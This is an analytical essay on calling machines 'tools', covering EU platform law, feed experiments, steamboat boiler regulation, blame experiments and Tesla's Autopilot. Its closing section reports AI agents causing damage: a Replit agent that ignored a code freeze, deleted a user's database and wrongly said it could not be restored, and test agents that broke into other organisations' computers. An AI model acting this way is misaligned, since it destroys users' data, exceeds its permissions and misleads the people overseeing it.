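The EU's Digital Services Act also protects companies from liability for users' posts in many circumstances, but it gives the largest ones duties concerning their own systems. These apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Once a year, and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks, such a company must assess how its service could contribute to four kinds of harm:

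- the spread of illegal content
- damage to fundamental rights
- damage to elections, public debate or public security
- harm to public health, to children, or to people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence

The assessment must cover the design of the recommender system. The company then has to take reasonable measures against the risks it finds, pay for an independent audit every year, and offer users at least one feed that does not use a profile of them. For the rumour about the shop, it would have to consider whether giving sharing a heavy weight spreads false alarms, and what a lower weight would do. It could not defend itself by saying that the user wrote the post. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states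 in landmark trial*), so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion.

Companies write these assessments themselves, so they may overlook or play down a hazard, as Knight did when it reviewed its controls. But the duty to assess a feature before launch has already led TikTok to withdraw one. In April 2024 TikTok introduced an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risks first. TikTok suspended the rewards within the month and in August promised not to bring them back in the EU.

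Enforcement against ranking has been slower. The companies' duties under the EU's Digital Services Act began in August 2023. The first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned its misleading account verification, its advertising records and researchers' access to its data. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law, and that the company had not properly assessed their effect on users' well-being.

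### What experiments on feeds have found

Rules about ranking are worth more if ranking does harm, and researchers disagree about how much it does. The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and moved a random selection of them to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but the researchers detected no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge.

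In a companion experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on eight kinds of attitude. They could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations, which is three points on a 100-point scale if answers have a standard deviation of 25.

These results are evidence against the idea that switching off an algorithm would quickly make people less partisan, but weaker evidence that ranking is harmless. Everyone else still had the ordinary feed, so the experiments could not detect whether engagement ranking had led politicians and publishers to write angrier posts. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, which may have made the ordinary feed look better than usual.

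Later experiments on X found effects. In one, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts hostile to the opposing party or to democratic norms. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, it moved such posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. In results published in 2025, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. This change is small enough to fit within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out. The experiment also changed which posts the ranking favoured, whereas the 2020 chronological feed removed the ranking's good and bad effects together.

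In another experiment, published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on made people about 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans care about. Turning it off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to. This could help explain the 2020 results, since Guess and colleagues had taken the algorithm away from people who had used it for years.

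None of these experiments tested the main issue in the New Mexico case. The state's expert estimated that 21 per cent of 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. He had adjusted survey data for other possible causes, which excludes them less reliably than a randomised experiment does, and his figure was for social media as a whole rather than for ranking. Meta's experts testified that the research does not establish that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive.

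### Immunity, growth and free speech

Uncertainty about the harm gave companies one reason to wait, but internal documents point more clearly to growth as the reason. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook staff found in 2020 that they could reduce false posts about politics and health by giving less weight to the prediction that a post would be widely reshared. Zuckerberg allowed the change for those subjects but, according to an employee's note of a meeting, did not want to extend it if there was a "material tradeoff" with the company's measure of engagement. The note connects a stated reason to a particular safety decision, and a document of that kind is missing for "we build the tools". Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified in the states' case that Meta had consistently put profit before safety. According to Ortutay and Chan, he added that the company earns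 nothing from people who put its product down.

The pursuit of growth doesn't fully explain why Facebook took three years to stop giving extra weight to angry reactions. From 2017 it gave an angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like, although staff warned that this could favour provocative posts. It cut the weight to zero in September 2020. The *Washington Post* reported that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

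Concern for free speech was partly sincere. A company that ranks posts by truth has to judge what is true, and governments may want to make that judgement for it. This is a good reason to hesitate before demoting political claims, but a much weaker one for limiting the number of Burmese-speaking staff or recommending children's accounts to strangers.

Legal immunity probably mattered more in the United States than elsewhere. As long as judges accepted that ranking was a neutral tool, a company could often get a lawsuit dismissed before it had to disclose internal documents, and it faced little legal risk from a harmful design. Meta made its largest concessions while a trial was under way, after several courts had allowed design claims to proceed. But it had already added some protections for teenagers after newspapers published leaked research in 2021, so publicity also had an effect. American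 immunity cannot explain the neglect of Myanmar in the same way, because few people there were likely to sue in California.

The neutral-tools cases are better evidence for tool framing than anything Zuckerberg said, because judges relied partly on that description to dismiss claims. But companies have not always described their feeds this way. Trade groups whose members include Meta told the Supreme Court in 2024 that choosing and ordering posts is an editorial activity, like a newspaper's, and that the Constitution therefore protects it. TikTok lost its immunity in *Anderson* because of that argument. It still helped Meta in New Mexico, where Biedscheid cited the Constitution alongside Section 230 when he declined to order changes to the algorithm. Even if a court stopped calling the feed a tool, it would still have to decide how far the government may regulate it as speech.

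## Steam boilers as a comparison

A steam boiler is a closed iron vessel of water heated by a fire. It makes no decisions, and nobody in the nineteenth century suggested that it did. Boilers therefore show how long safety engineering can take when a machine really is a passive instrument. In the United States, they exploded on steamboats for more than 30 years before Congress passed an effective law, and effective laws for factory boilers took another half-century.

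### Why boilers exploded

Steamboats on the Mississippi and Ohio rivers used high-pressure steam because they needed a great deal of power to move against the current. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a typical boat with up to seven cylindrical boilers, each about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch wrought iron. Hot gases from the furnace passed through two tubes, or flues, that ran through the water.

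The stress in the wall of a thin cylinder is the pressure multiplied by the radius and divided by the thickness. At a pressure of 110 pounds per square inch (psi), this gives:

110 × 21 ÷ 0.25 = 9,240 psi

According to Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008), crews usually ran their boilers at 175 to 200 psi. At 200 psi, the stress in the shell rose to 16,800 psi, and poor iron, rust or a crack at a rivet hole could then cause it to split. Water under pressure stays liquid well above its normal boiling point, so when the shell split and the pressure dropped, much of the water turned to steam at once.

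Most explosions happened at or near docks. The engine drove the pump that fed water to the boilers, so the pump stopped when the boat stopped to load, but the fire kept burning. The water normally stood only about an inch above the flues. Once it fell below them, the bare metal overheated and weakened.

### Why people blamed the engineers

In December 1850 Captain Thomas Haldeman saw the steamboat *Knoxville* explode near his own boat in New Orleans. The blast threw the *Knoxville*'s iron safe over two boats and into a third. Haldeman blamed the engineer, who had refused that day to buy a pamphlet on explosions. But he also wanted Congress to require an automatic warning device that the pamphlet's author had invented.

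People commonly blamed the crew for boiler accidents. As Bernhardt recounts, coroners' inquests tended to blame people rather than the technology, and President Andrew Jackson told Congress in 1833 that the accidents were largely due to "criminal negligence". Critics accused engineers of drunkenness and bad character. Some engineers had trained for only three months.

Steamboat engineers took risks, and many habitually disabled the safety valve, which releases steam when the pressure gets too high. But they had a reason to keep the pressure up, because a boat that lost power in a strong current could hit the rocks or another boat. Owners had also replaced many skilled engineers with cheaper ones.

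### The Franklin Institute's experiments

An explosion on the steamboat *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824. A bill in the House of Representatives proposed an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, but it failed. After the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing at least 40, the Treasury paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted applied science. Historians consider this payment the first federal grant for scientific research.

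Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, led the work. His team watched water boil through a glass window in a small test boiler and blew up other boilers in a quarry. They showed that the water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen, contrary to a popular theory that exploding hydrogen burst the boilers. The more cold water they injected into overheated steam, the more the pressure fell, which contradicted another theory that the water would turn to steam and burst the boiler. They also found that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

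Few people on the rivers read the results. The report appeared in the institute's journal and in only 500 separate copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in his own report, which had a print run of 10,000.

Bernhardt considers lack of expertise the greatest obstacle to regulation. Yet a committee in Philadelphia had recommended two of the main remedies by the mid-1820s, before the experiments began. It wanted a pressure test for every boiler and a second safety valve, locked so the crew could not tamper with it. France already used both. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, reports that Pennsylvania's legislature ignored the recommendations. The causes were poorly understood, but that cannot fully explain why Congress took until 1852 to adopt these remedies.

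Politics and money explain much of the rest. Two Democratic presidents supported regulation, but opponents in Congress, mostly Democrats, argued that it would violate property rights. Individual states could do little, because a boat on the lower Mississippi might pass through ten of them. Safety devices could cost $150 or more, and many boat owners were short of cash.

### The law of 1838

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress responded in July with an act to protect steamboat passengers. It required boiler inspections every six months but set no test for the boilers to pass. The inspector only had to give an opinion on whether they were "sound and fit for use", and the owner paid him $5 for it. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent.

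The Act was much more specific about people's liability. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years of hard labour for manslaughter. In a lawsuit, an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

This law is close to what critics of tool framing would predict, since it threatened the people in charge of the boiler with punishment but barely regulated the boiler's design. Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no significant effect on explosions.

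### The law of 1852

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much stricter law for passenger steamboats. Inspectors now received a salary, so their income no longer depended on pleasing an owner. Once a year they had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit for high-pressure boilers. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split in the test without exploding.

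The standard boiler was 42 inches across with quarter-inch plates, and it was allowed to work at up to 110 psi after passing a test at 165 psi. Inspectors had to rate other boilers by their strength compared with this one. For example, a 42-inch boiler whose plates had been thinned by rust to three-sixteenths of an inch would have three-quarters of the standard strength and a limit of 82.5 psi.

Manufacturers had to stamp their iron with their name and its quality. Boats had to have a water supply that worked even when they were not moving, which dealt with the danger at docks. Inspectors could also put one safety valve entirely out of the crew's control.

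Congress still blamed engineers. The 1852 law required them to have licences and made overloading a safety valve punishable by prison. But distrust of the crew was also a reason for better engineering, because a locked valve protects passengers from an engineer who would have disabled it. The Treasury went further and promoted the device Haldeman had recommended, which contained a metal alloy that melted when the boiler got too hot. Officials saw it as a safeguard against incompetent engineers. The engineers called it a "humbug", it apparently worked badly, and it had disappeared by the early 1860s.

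Congress regulated the iron, valves and water supply of steam boilers without anyone first deciding that a boiler was more than a tool. Boilers were described the same way in 1838 and 1852, so the description cannot explain why the 1852 law was so much stricter. This is strong evidence that a machine can get serious safety rules while still being called a tool.

### Deaths before and after 1852

The best figures cover the western rivers, where about four-fifths of deaths from steamboat explosions occurred. Multiplying Langlois and colleagues' yearly rates by their estimates of the distance that passengers and crew travelled gives these totals:

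| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1837–1844 | 74 | 777 | 6.0 billion | 130 |
| 1845–1852 | 103 | 1,191 | 12.0 billion | 99 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 20.8 billion | 28 |

Deaths halved after the 1852 law, although people travelled much further. But steamboats were already getting safer. Better water gauges, and pumps that could feed the boilers while a boat was docked, came into wide use in the years just before the law. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the law. Their projection implies about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that took place.

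The timing also suggests that the law reduced explosions. They fell from 16 in 1852 to five in 1853, too suddenly to be explained by the gradual spread of better pumps. But Langlois and two colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did. Bernhardt reads an earlier dissertation by one of those colleagues, Denault, as finding no provable effect of the inspection service.

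The death counts are uncertain. An encyclopedia article, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, reports that explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the law, whereas the rates above work out to 238 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. Explosions elsewhere are unlikely to account for such a large difference. The figures for 1860 agree better. Inspectors counted 80 deaths from explosions nationwide, and Scientific American added 45 from a late accident at Baton Rouge, for a total of 125, compared with 111 on the western rivers. None of these figures includes collisions, which killed 308 people in 1860, nearly all of them in one disaster on Lake Michigan.

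### Factory boilers and the engineers' code

The 1852 law did not cover boilers on land, and no state had a legal code for them in the nineteenth century, according to *Engineering History* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). On 10 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. This time an expert explicitly cleared the operator. J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes an insurance company manager who found no carelessness and blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover".

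Manufacturers objected to "needless government interference", but ASME helped overcome their opposition, and Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907. The society then wrote a code that other states could adopt. ASME published the first edition, dated 1914, as a 114-page book in 1915.

Steamboat and factory boilers were similar machines, but comparable rules for factory boilers came 55 years later, even though Congress had already shown that pressure tests and inspections were workable. People regarded both kinds of boiler as tools, so that view can't explain the delay. One likely reason is that Congress could regulate boats travelling between states, while factory regulation was left to each state. Steamboat disasters also killed paying passengers in public, which put more pressure on politicians.

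The long delays with boilers happened without anyone playing down what the machines could do, so a similar delay for an autopilot or a trading algorithm isn't enough to show that calling it a tool caused the delay. But the boiler case can't show that the wording is harmless, because people never described boilers any other way. The wording may have made each delay a little easier to defend.

### Leveson's comparison with software

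In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, Leveson (1992) used the history of boilers to warn software engineers. Engines had improved faster than boilers, and she thought computer hardware was likewise improving faster than the methods for writing safe software. Inventors had added safety valves and other devices without understanding why boilers exploded, and explosions continued. She thought companies were making the same mistake by adopting software techniques without testing whether they worked. Operators took most of the blame for accidents in both fields.

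She recommended simple designs, independent hardware protection and experiments to test safety methods, but she did not want to stop engineers from using computers. A computerised shutdown system at a Canadian nuclear plant had about 6,000 lines of code and well-established safety features. A British system then under review had 100,000 lines and combined control with shutdown, although the usual rule was to keep them separate.

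The comparison is weakest on testing. A boiler that holds water at 165 psi can run at 110 psi with a margin of safety, at least until heat and rust weaken it. Software has no such margin, because a program that passes a difficult test may still fail on an easier input that nobody tried. The Therac-25's software failed in this way when an operator quickly corrected an entry.

Leveson also relied on a 1966 history by John Burke, which presented unregulated steamboats as a failure that only federal law could correct. Langlois and colleagues wrote their paper to challenge that account, and the fall in deaths per mile before 1852 supports them. Leveson's emphasis on scientific understanding also fits the 1852 law imperfectly. She writes that engineers did not understand how boilers generated steam until well after the middle of the century, but explosions had fallen sharply by then. Testing boilers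 well above their working pressure did not require a complete theory of why they burst.

The IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society reprinted her essay in its newsletter in 2021. In it, she warned against names that promise too much, which she called "wishful labeling". She objected to "expert system" because it encouraged people to assume that a program reasoned like an expert, which she thought its makers should have to prove. She preferred the older and duller name "production-rule system".

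One of her examples suggests that treating software as more of a tool can even make it safer. A major airline she did not name gave its maintenance staff an expert system, and the quality of their work fell because they stopped making their own decisions. Quality rose again after the airline changed the program so that it only provided information, and only when staff asked for it.

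## Experiments on wording, blame and attention

When the airline in Leveson's essay turned its expert system into a plain source of information, it changed both what the program did and how staff thought of it. Historical cases nearly always combine these changes, but an experimenter can keep the machine the same and change a single word. Several have done so since 2020. Most gave people a short fictional story and asked them to rate how responsible each party was. They often report differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large.

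### Blaming something that people consider a tool

Tool framing assumes that people who see a machine as an instrument will hold its user responsible. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) tested this with 746 people. They read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility with another car approaching. The driver had an AI assistant that warned by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Depending on the version, the assistant was on or off, and the driver crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100.

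Participants regarded the assistant as a tool in every version but still gave it part of the responsibility. After a crash, the assistant's responsibility rating was 47 points higher if it had been on (0.95 standard deviations), and the driver's was 28 points lower (0.54 standard deviations). The assistant got far more credit than blame, gaining 137 points when the driver avoided the crash. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

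In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues used a warning system without AI and found no significant change in either rating after a crash. This null result is tentative, because the driver's rating still fell by 17 points when the device was on, with a confidence interval of about 6 to 29, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the AI and non-AI studies.

AI can also increase the human's share of the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants considered a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants, with no indication of which member had caused it. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a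 person (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations), even when they imagined themselves as the human. They apparently did so because they considered the AI less autonomous.

The two sets of results are compatible, because people seem to blame AI more than a simple warning device and less than a colleague. The bank studies also show something like Elish's moral crumple zone, since participants blamed the human more without any evidence of fault.

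How much the AI decides for itself matters too. In Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, an AI system hacks bank accounts to make money for its user. In some versions the user told it to hack the accounts, and in others the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method. Just over 50 people read each of these versions. In a later study, 80 people per version read about a system split into a language model, which did the planning, and an "agentic tool", which carried out the plan. These are the average blame ratings out of 100:

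| Who chose hacking | Description of the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | One system | 87 | 47 |
| User | Model and agentic tool | 93 | Model 48, tool 50 |
| AI | One system | 50 | 74 |
| AI | Model and agentic tool | 28 | Model 70, tool 79 |

People blamed the component even though it was called a tool. When the AI chose the method, they blamed the agentic tool significantly more than the language model that directed it, but the difference was not significant when the user chose. Carro and Lagnado did not test the same component under another name, so their study can't show how the word itself affected blame. The fall in the user's blame from 50 to 28 is also uncertain, because the two figures come from different people in separate studies.

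In another of their studies, the story mentioned that the AI's developer had skipped security tests. People rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes of the harm, and held the user less responsible than when the story didn't mention a developer. The published results text for this study was mistakenly copied from another study, so readers can't fully check the statistics. If the finding holds, it supports Elish's concern about accident reports, since people may blame the operator partly because nobody has told them what the manufacturer did.

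### Feeling responsible and being responsible

In *Don't blame me*, the 274 participants made decisions themselves instead of judging a story. They watched a delivery drone get into trouble ten times and each time had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen showed six actions, but for some groups a simulated AI system had greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the final round, every action led to a crash.

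People with one available action felt much less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. The published test statistic implies that the number of options accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in ranked ratings, which is a large effect. Ratings of the AI's developer did not change. It is unclear whether ratings of the AI itself did, because the abstract of *Don't blame me* reports no change, while the results section gives a significant difference between the groups with one option and six.

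Someone with a single button may therefore not feel responsible, even if they are responsible according to the manual. It is less clear that this makes the system more dangerous. Participants with only one option made the best decisions, because the AI had removed the wrong options.

The law can also change who is blamed. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in fictional cases, including a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that had deployed the system.

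Some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues calculated the shift. These jurors accepted that the AI could not be at fault but, unlike Nissenbaum, they did not always shift its blame to the company behind it.

### The same system as a tool and as an agent

The most direct test of tool framing is about art. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with a machine-learning algorithm for $432,500, and publicity for the sale often credited the algorithm as if it were the artist. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described a similar system to about 320 people as either an artist's tool or an AI artist. Some read that the work had sold well, and others read that it had broken copyright law and led to a fine.

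When the system was described as a tool, people assigned more responsibility to the artist who used it and less to the technologist who created the algorithm. Judging by the published statistics, each difference was about 0.4 standard deviations. The same shift appeared in how participants divided the $400,000 award or fine. Critics of tool framing would predict this result. However, the "agent" version made the AI sound human as well as independent, and Epstein and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

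The evidence from more dangerous settings is weaker. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. One version described the model as acting ("it recommended a dangerous home cure"), and the other described it as the company's instrument. On average, students rated the AI's responsibility at 50 out of 100 with the agent wording and 49 with the instrument wording. The company's average was slightly higher with the agent wording, at 72 against 69, although Petersen and Almor conclude that this wording reduced the company's responsibility. The effects they report appear only in statistical models that also account for participants' experience with AI.

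A much larger study also found that wording had little effect. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 Americans about harm caused by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. They described each as either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". People held the autonomous ones more responsible, but by a standard measure this wording explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in their ratings, compared with 35 per cent for whether a human or a machine had caused the harm.

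### "Algorithm", "computer program" and "AI"

Other names affect people's impressions of a machine more than their estimate of what it can do. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, gave each of 397 people one of ten terms for a system that makes or supports decisions. The term explained 44 per cent of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18 per cent in how competent it seemed and 14 per cent in how controllable it seemed. People thought a "computer program" was easier to control than "artificial intelligence". Yet the term did not significantly affect how they rated the system against humans on 13 tasks, including diagnosing illness and predicting the weather.

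In a second study, 622 people read about a system or a human manager that assigned maintenance work or evaluated employees' phone calls. They trusted the system more and thought it fairer when it was called an "algorithm" than when it was called "artificial intelligence", but the wording did not affect their answers to a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just. Of all the terms for the system, "sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings for evaluating employees and the least favourable for assigning work.

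Langer and colleagues did not ask who should be held responsible for mistakes, so their results provide little evidence about blame. The results do suggest that names could affect oversight, because a manager who thinks of a system as an easily controlled computer program may see less need to limit what it can do.

### Tesla's Autopilot

A name is most dangerous when it leads people to stop doing something that safety depends on. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on the names of five driver-assistance systems, without naming the manufacturers. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot". No more than a third thought so for any other name, including Cadillac's Super Cruise, which was designed for hands-free driving. The survey doesn't isolate the effect of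 the name, since many drivers will have heard of Tesla's Autopilot, and it recorded opinions rather than behaviour.

Autopilot can steer and control speed, but it is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of 0 to 5, so the person behind the wheel is still driving. An aircraft's autopilot also needs supervision, so a pilot might have interpreted the name correctly, but drivers don't have a pilot's training. They may learn about a new feature only from a software update's notes, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

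Knowing the system's limits did not always keep drivers attentive. Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested Autopilot himself shortly before the first fatal US crash involving it, in 2016. He wrote that he had become so comfortable that he drove past exits while "immersed in emails or calls". The name almost certainly did not mislead him, so the system's smooth performance was probably enough to make him inattentive.

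The US road-safety regulator examined nearly a thousand crashes. Kahn and colleagues report that it found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, and that it concluded the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and to suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later, the regulator opened an investigation into the recall's software update.

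In one of the crashes, on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report.

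The jury held the driver mostly, but not entirely, responsible. The percentage doesn't show how much weight the jurors gave to the name. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court to overturn the award, or at least to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, about $129 million. They argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation.

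In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" in its marketing was misleading. Tesla is also fighting class actions by buyers who say it deceived them about its cars' ability to drive themselves. It has told a federal appeals court that nothing proves all of these buyers saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Likewise, nobody knows how many of the drivers in the crashes relied on the name "Autopilot".

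Tesla gave its system a name that suggested the car could drive itself, but still framed it as a tool, with Elon Musk holding the driver responsible. A more modest name, such as "lane-keeping aid", would have made the system sound more like a tool and probably encouraged fewer people to let go of the wheel.

### What keeps people alert

The classic experiment on automation complacency varied the automation's reliability rather than the wording. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 40 people operate a flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

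People caught about a third of the faults that the system missed when its reliability was constant, compared with about four in five when its reliability varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When people only had to monitor the engines, they caught nearly all the faults in both conditions. Complacency therefore depended on how consistently the system performed and on how much else people had to do.

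The result suggests that the hypothetical crane in the steel yard could be more dangerous than estimated. If its operator caught only a third of the faults instead of nine in ten, a plate would cross the walkway every 75 working days instead of every 500.

Wording can still affect how carefully people check work. In January 2026, Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues at the BCG Henderson Institute registered a trial called *AI Framing and Review Behavior* in the AEA RCT Registry. Managers in human resources and finance reviewed identical documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers told some of them that an AI tool had produced the work, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had produced it, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had written it.

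Whether an AI agent was called an employee or a tool made hardly any difference to most managers, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. But among the 23 per cent whose organisations already listed AI agents on their staff charts, managers who thought an AI employee had done the work caught about 16 per cent fewer errors than those who thought they were checking a tool's output. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) puts the reduction at 18 per cent, and adds that managers' own accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points while the AI's rose by 8.

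The whole survey covered 1,261 managers, according to MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy. The affected group therefore had about 290 people, or fewer than 100 for each label. Organisations that put AI on their staff charts may differ from others in ways that affect the result. As in studies of clinicians who check AI advice, the managers may also have been more careful in the study than they are at work.

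If the finding holds up, calling an AI a tool has a benefit that critics of the term tend to overlook. It may make users more careful for the same reason that it makes others blame them. Wiles compares the AI to a spreadsheet, whose mistakes people treat as their own until someone gives it a human name. The extra care helps when the user can see the error, but not when the fault is a dusty sensor, because only the manufacturer could have installed a second one.

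### The missing experiment on engineers

These experiments measured judgments and attention. None tested whether calling a machine a tool would lead engineers to leave out safeguards or managers to cut safety budgets.

The closest evidence comes from interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies, reported in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026). When teams regarded a language model as a tool, they could usually get it approved under existing procedures. They planned human reviews of its output and treated errors as limitations of the tool or as misuse. When a model seemed more like a teammate, they worried about who would answer for its mistakes, and sometimes delayed or abandoned the project. One engineer recalled that the breakthrough came from making the role clearer, not from making the model better.

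The interviews suggest that calling a system a tool can lead teams to add human reviews while making it easier to get a product approved. They also fit the concern that designers treat faults as the user's problem. But they can't establish whether the label or these practices came first, and a team may call a model a tool because it has already restricted what the model can do.

A randomised experiment could separate the effect of the word "tool" from that of the liability rule. Researchers would give safety engineers a specification for an AI system that pays a company's invoices, a list of its known faults and $100,000 to spend on safety. The specifications would be identical except that half would call the system a tool and half an autonomous agent. Within each half, researchers would tell some engineers that the user is legally responsible for wrong payments, and the others that the manufacturer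 is.

Each engineer would divide the money among user training, warnings, payment limits, an independent automatic check and further testing. The researchers would mainly measure the share spent on the design rather than on the user. If the word "tool" reduced that share regardless of who was liable, this would be the first direct evidence for the strong form of the claim. If only the liability rule mattered, reformers would do better to change the law than the wording. The researchers could also vary the price of the automatic check to compare the effect of wording with that of cost.

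The study would have to be fairly large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is 16 divided by the square of the expected effect. For an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, that gives:

16 ÷ 0.25² = 256

Comparing the two wordings would therefore take 512 engineers. Testing whether the wording mattered more under one liability rule than the other would take about four times as many, if the difference were the same size.

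The engineers would still be spending imaginary money. A company with many product teams could run a more realistic trial by randomly assigning each team one of two risk-assessment forms that differ only in how they describe the system. Over the next year or two, it would record how long each team took to fix reported hazards and how often the team relied on a person to catch a fault. Companies have good reason to refuse, because an injured customer's lawyers could later ask to see the results.

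## AI agent failures in 2025 and 2026 and how companies explained them

Several companies have had to explain publicly why their AI agents did damage and what they would change. An agent deleted a customer's database in July 2025, and another was involved in an Amazon outage that December. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. The companies blamed the person using the agent, the security around it, the agent's own behaviour, or some combination. They all had reputations to protect, and outsiders have checked only some of their claims.

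### Replit's deleted database

Replit runs an online service where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. The software investor Jason Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days when it deleted his app's database of business executives, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin had declared a "code freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also told him he could not restore an earlier version, but that he recovered the data by hand.

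In posts quoted by The Stack, Lemkin accepted that Replit was "a tool, with flaws like every tool", but he didn't take the blame himself. He asked how anyone could use Replit for a live product if it ignored orders and deleted the database.

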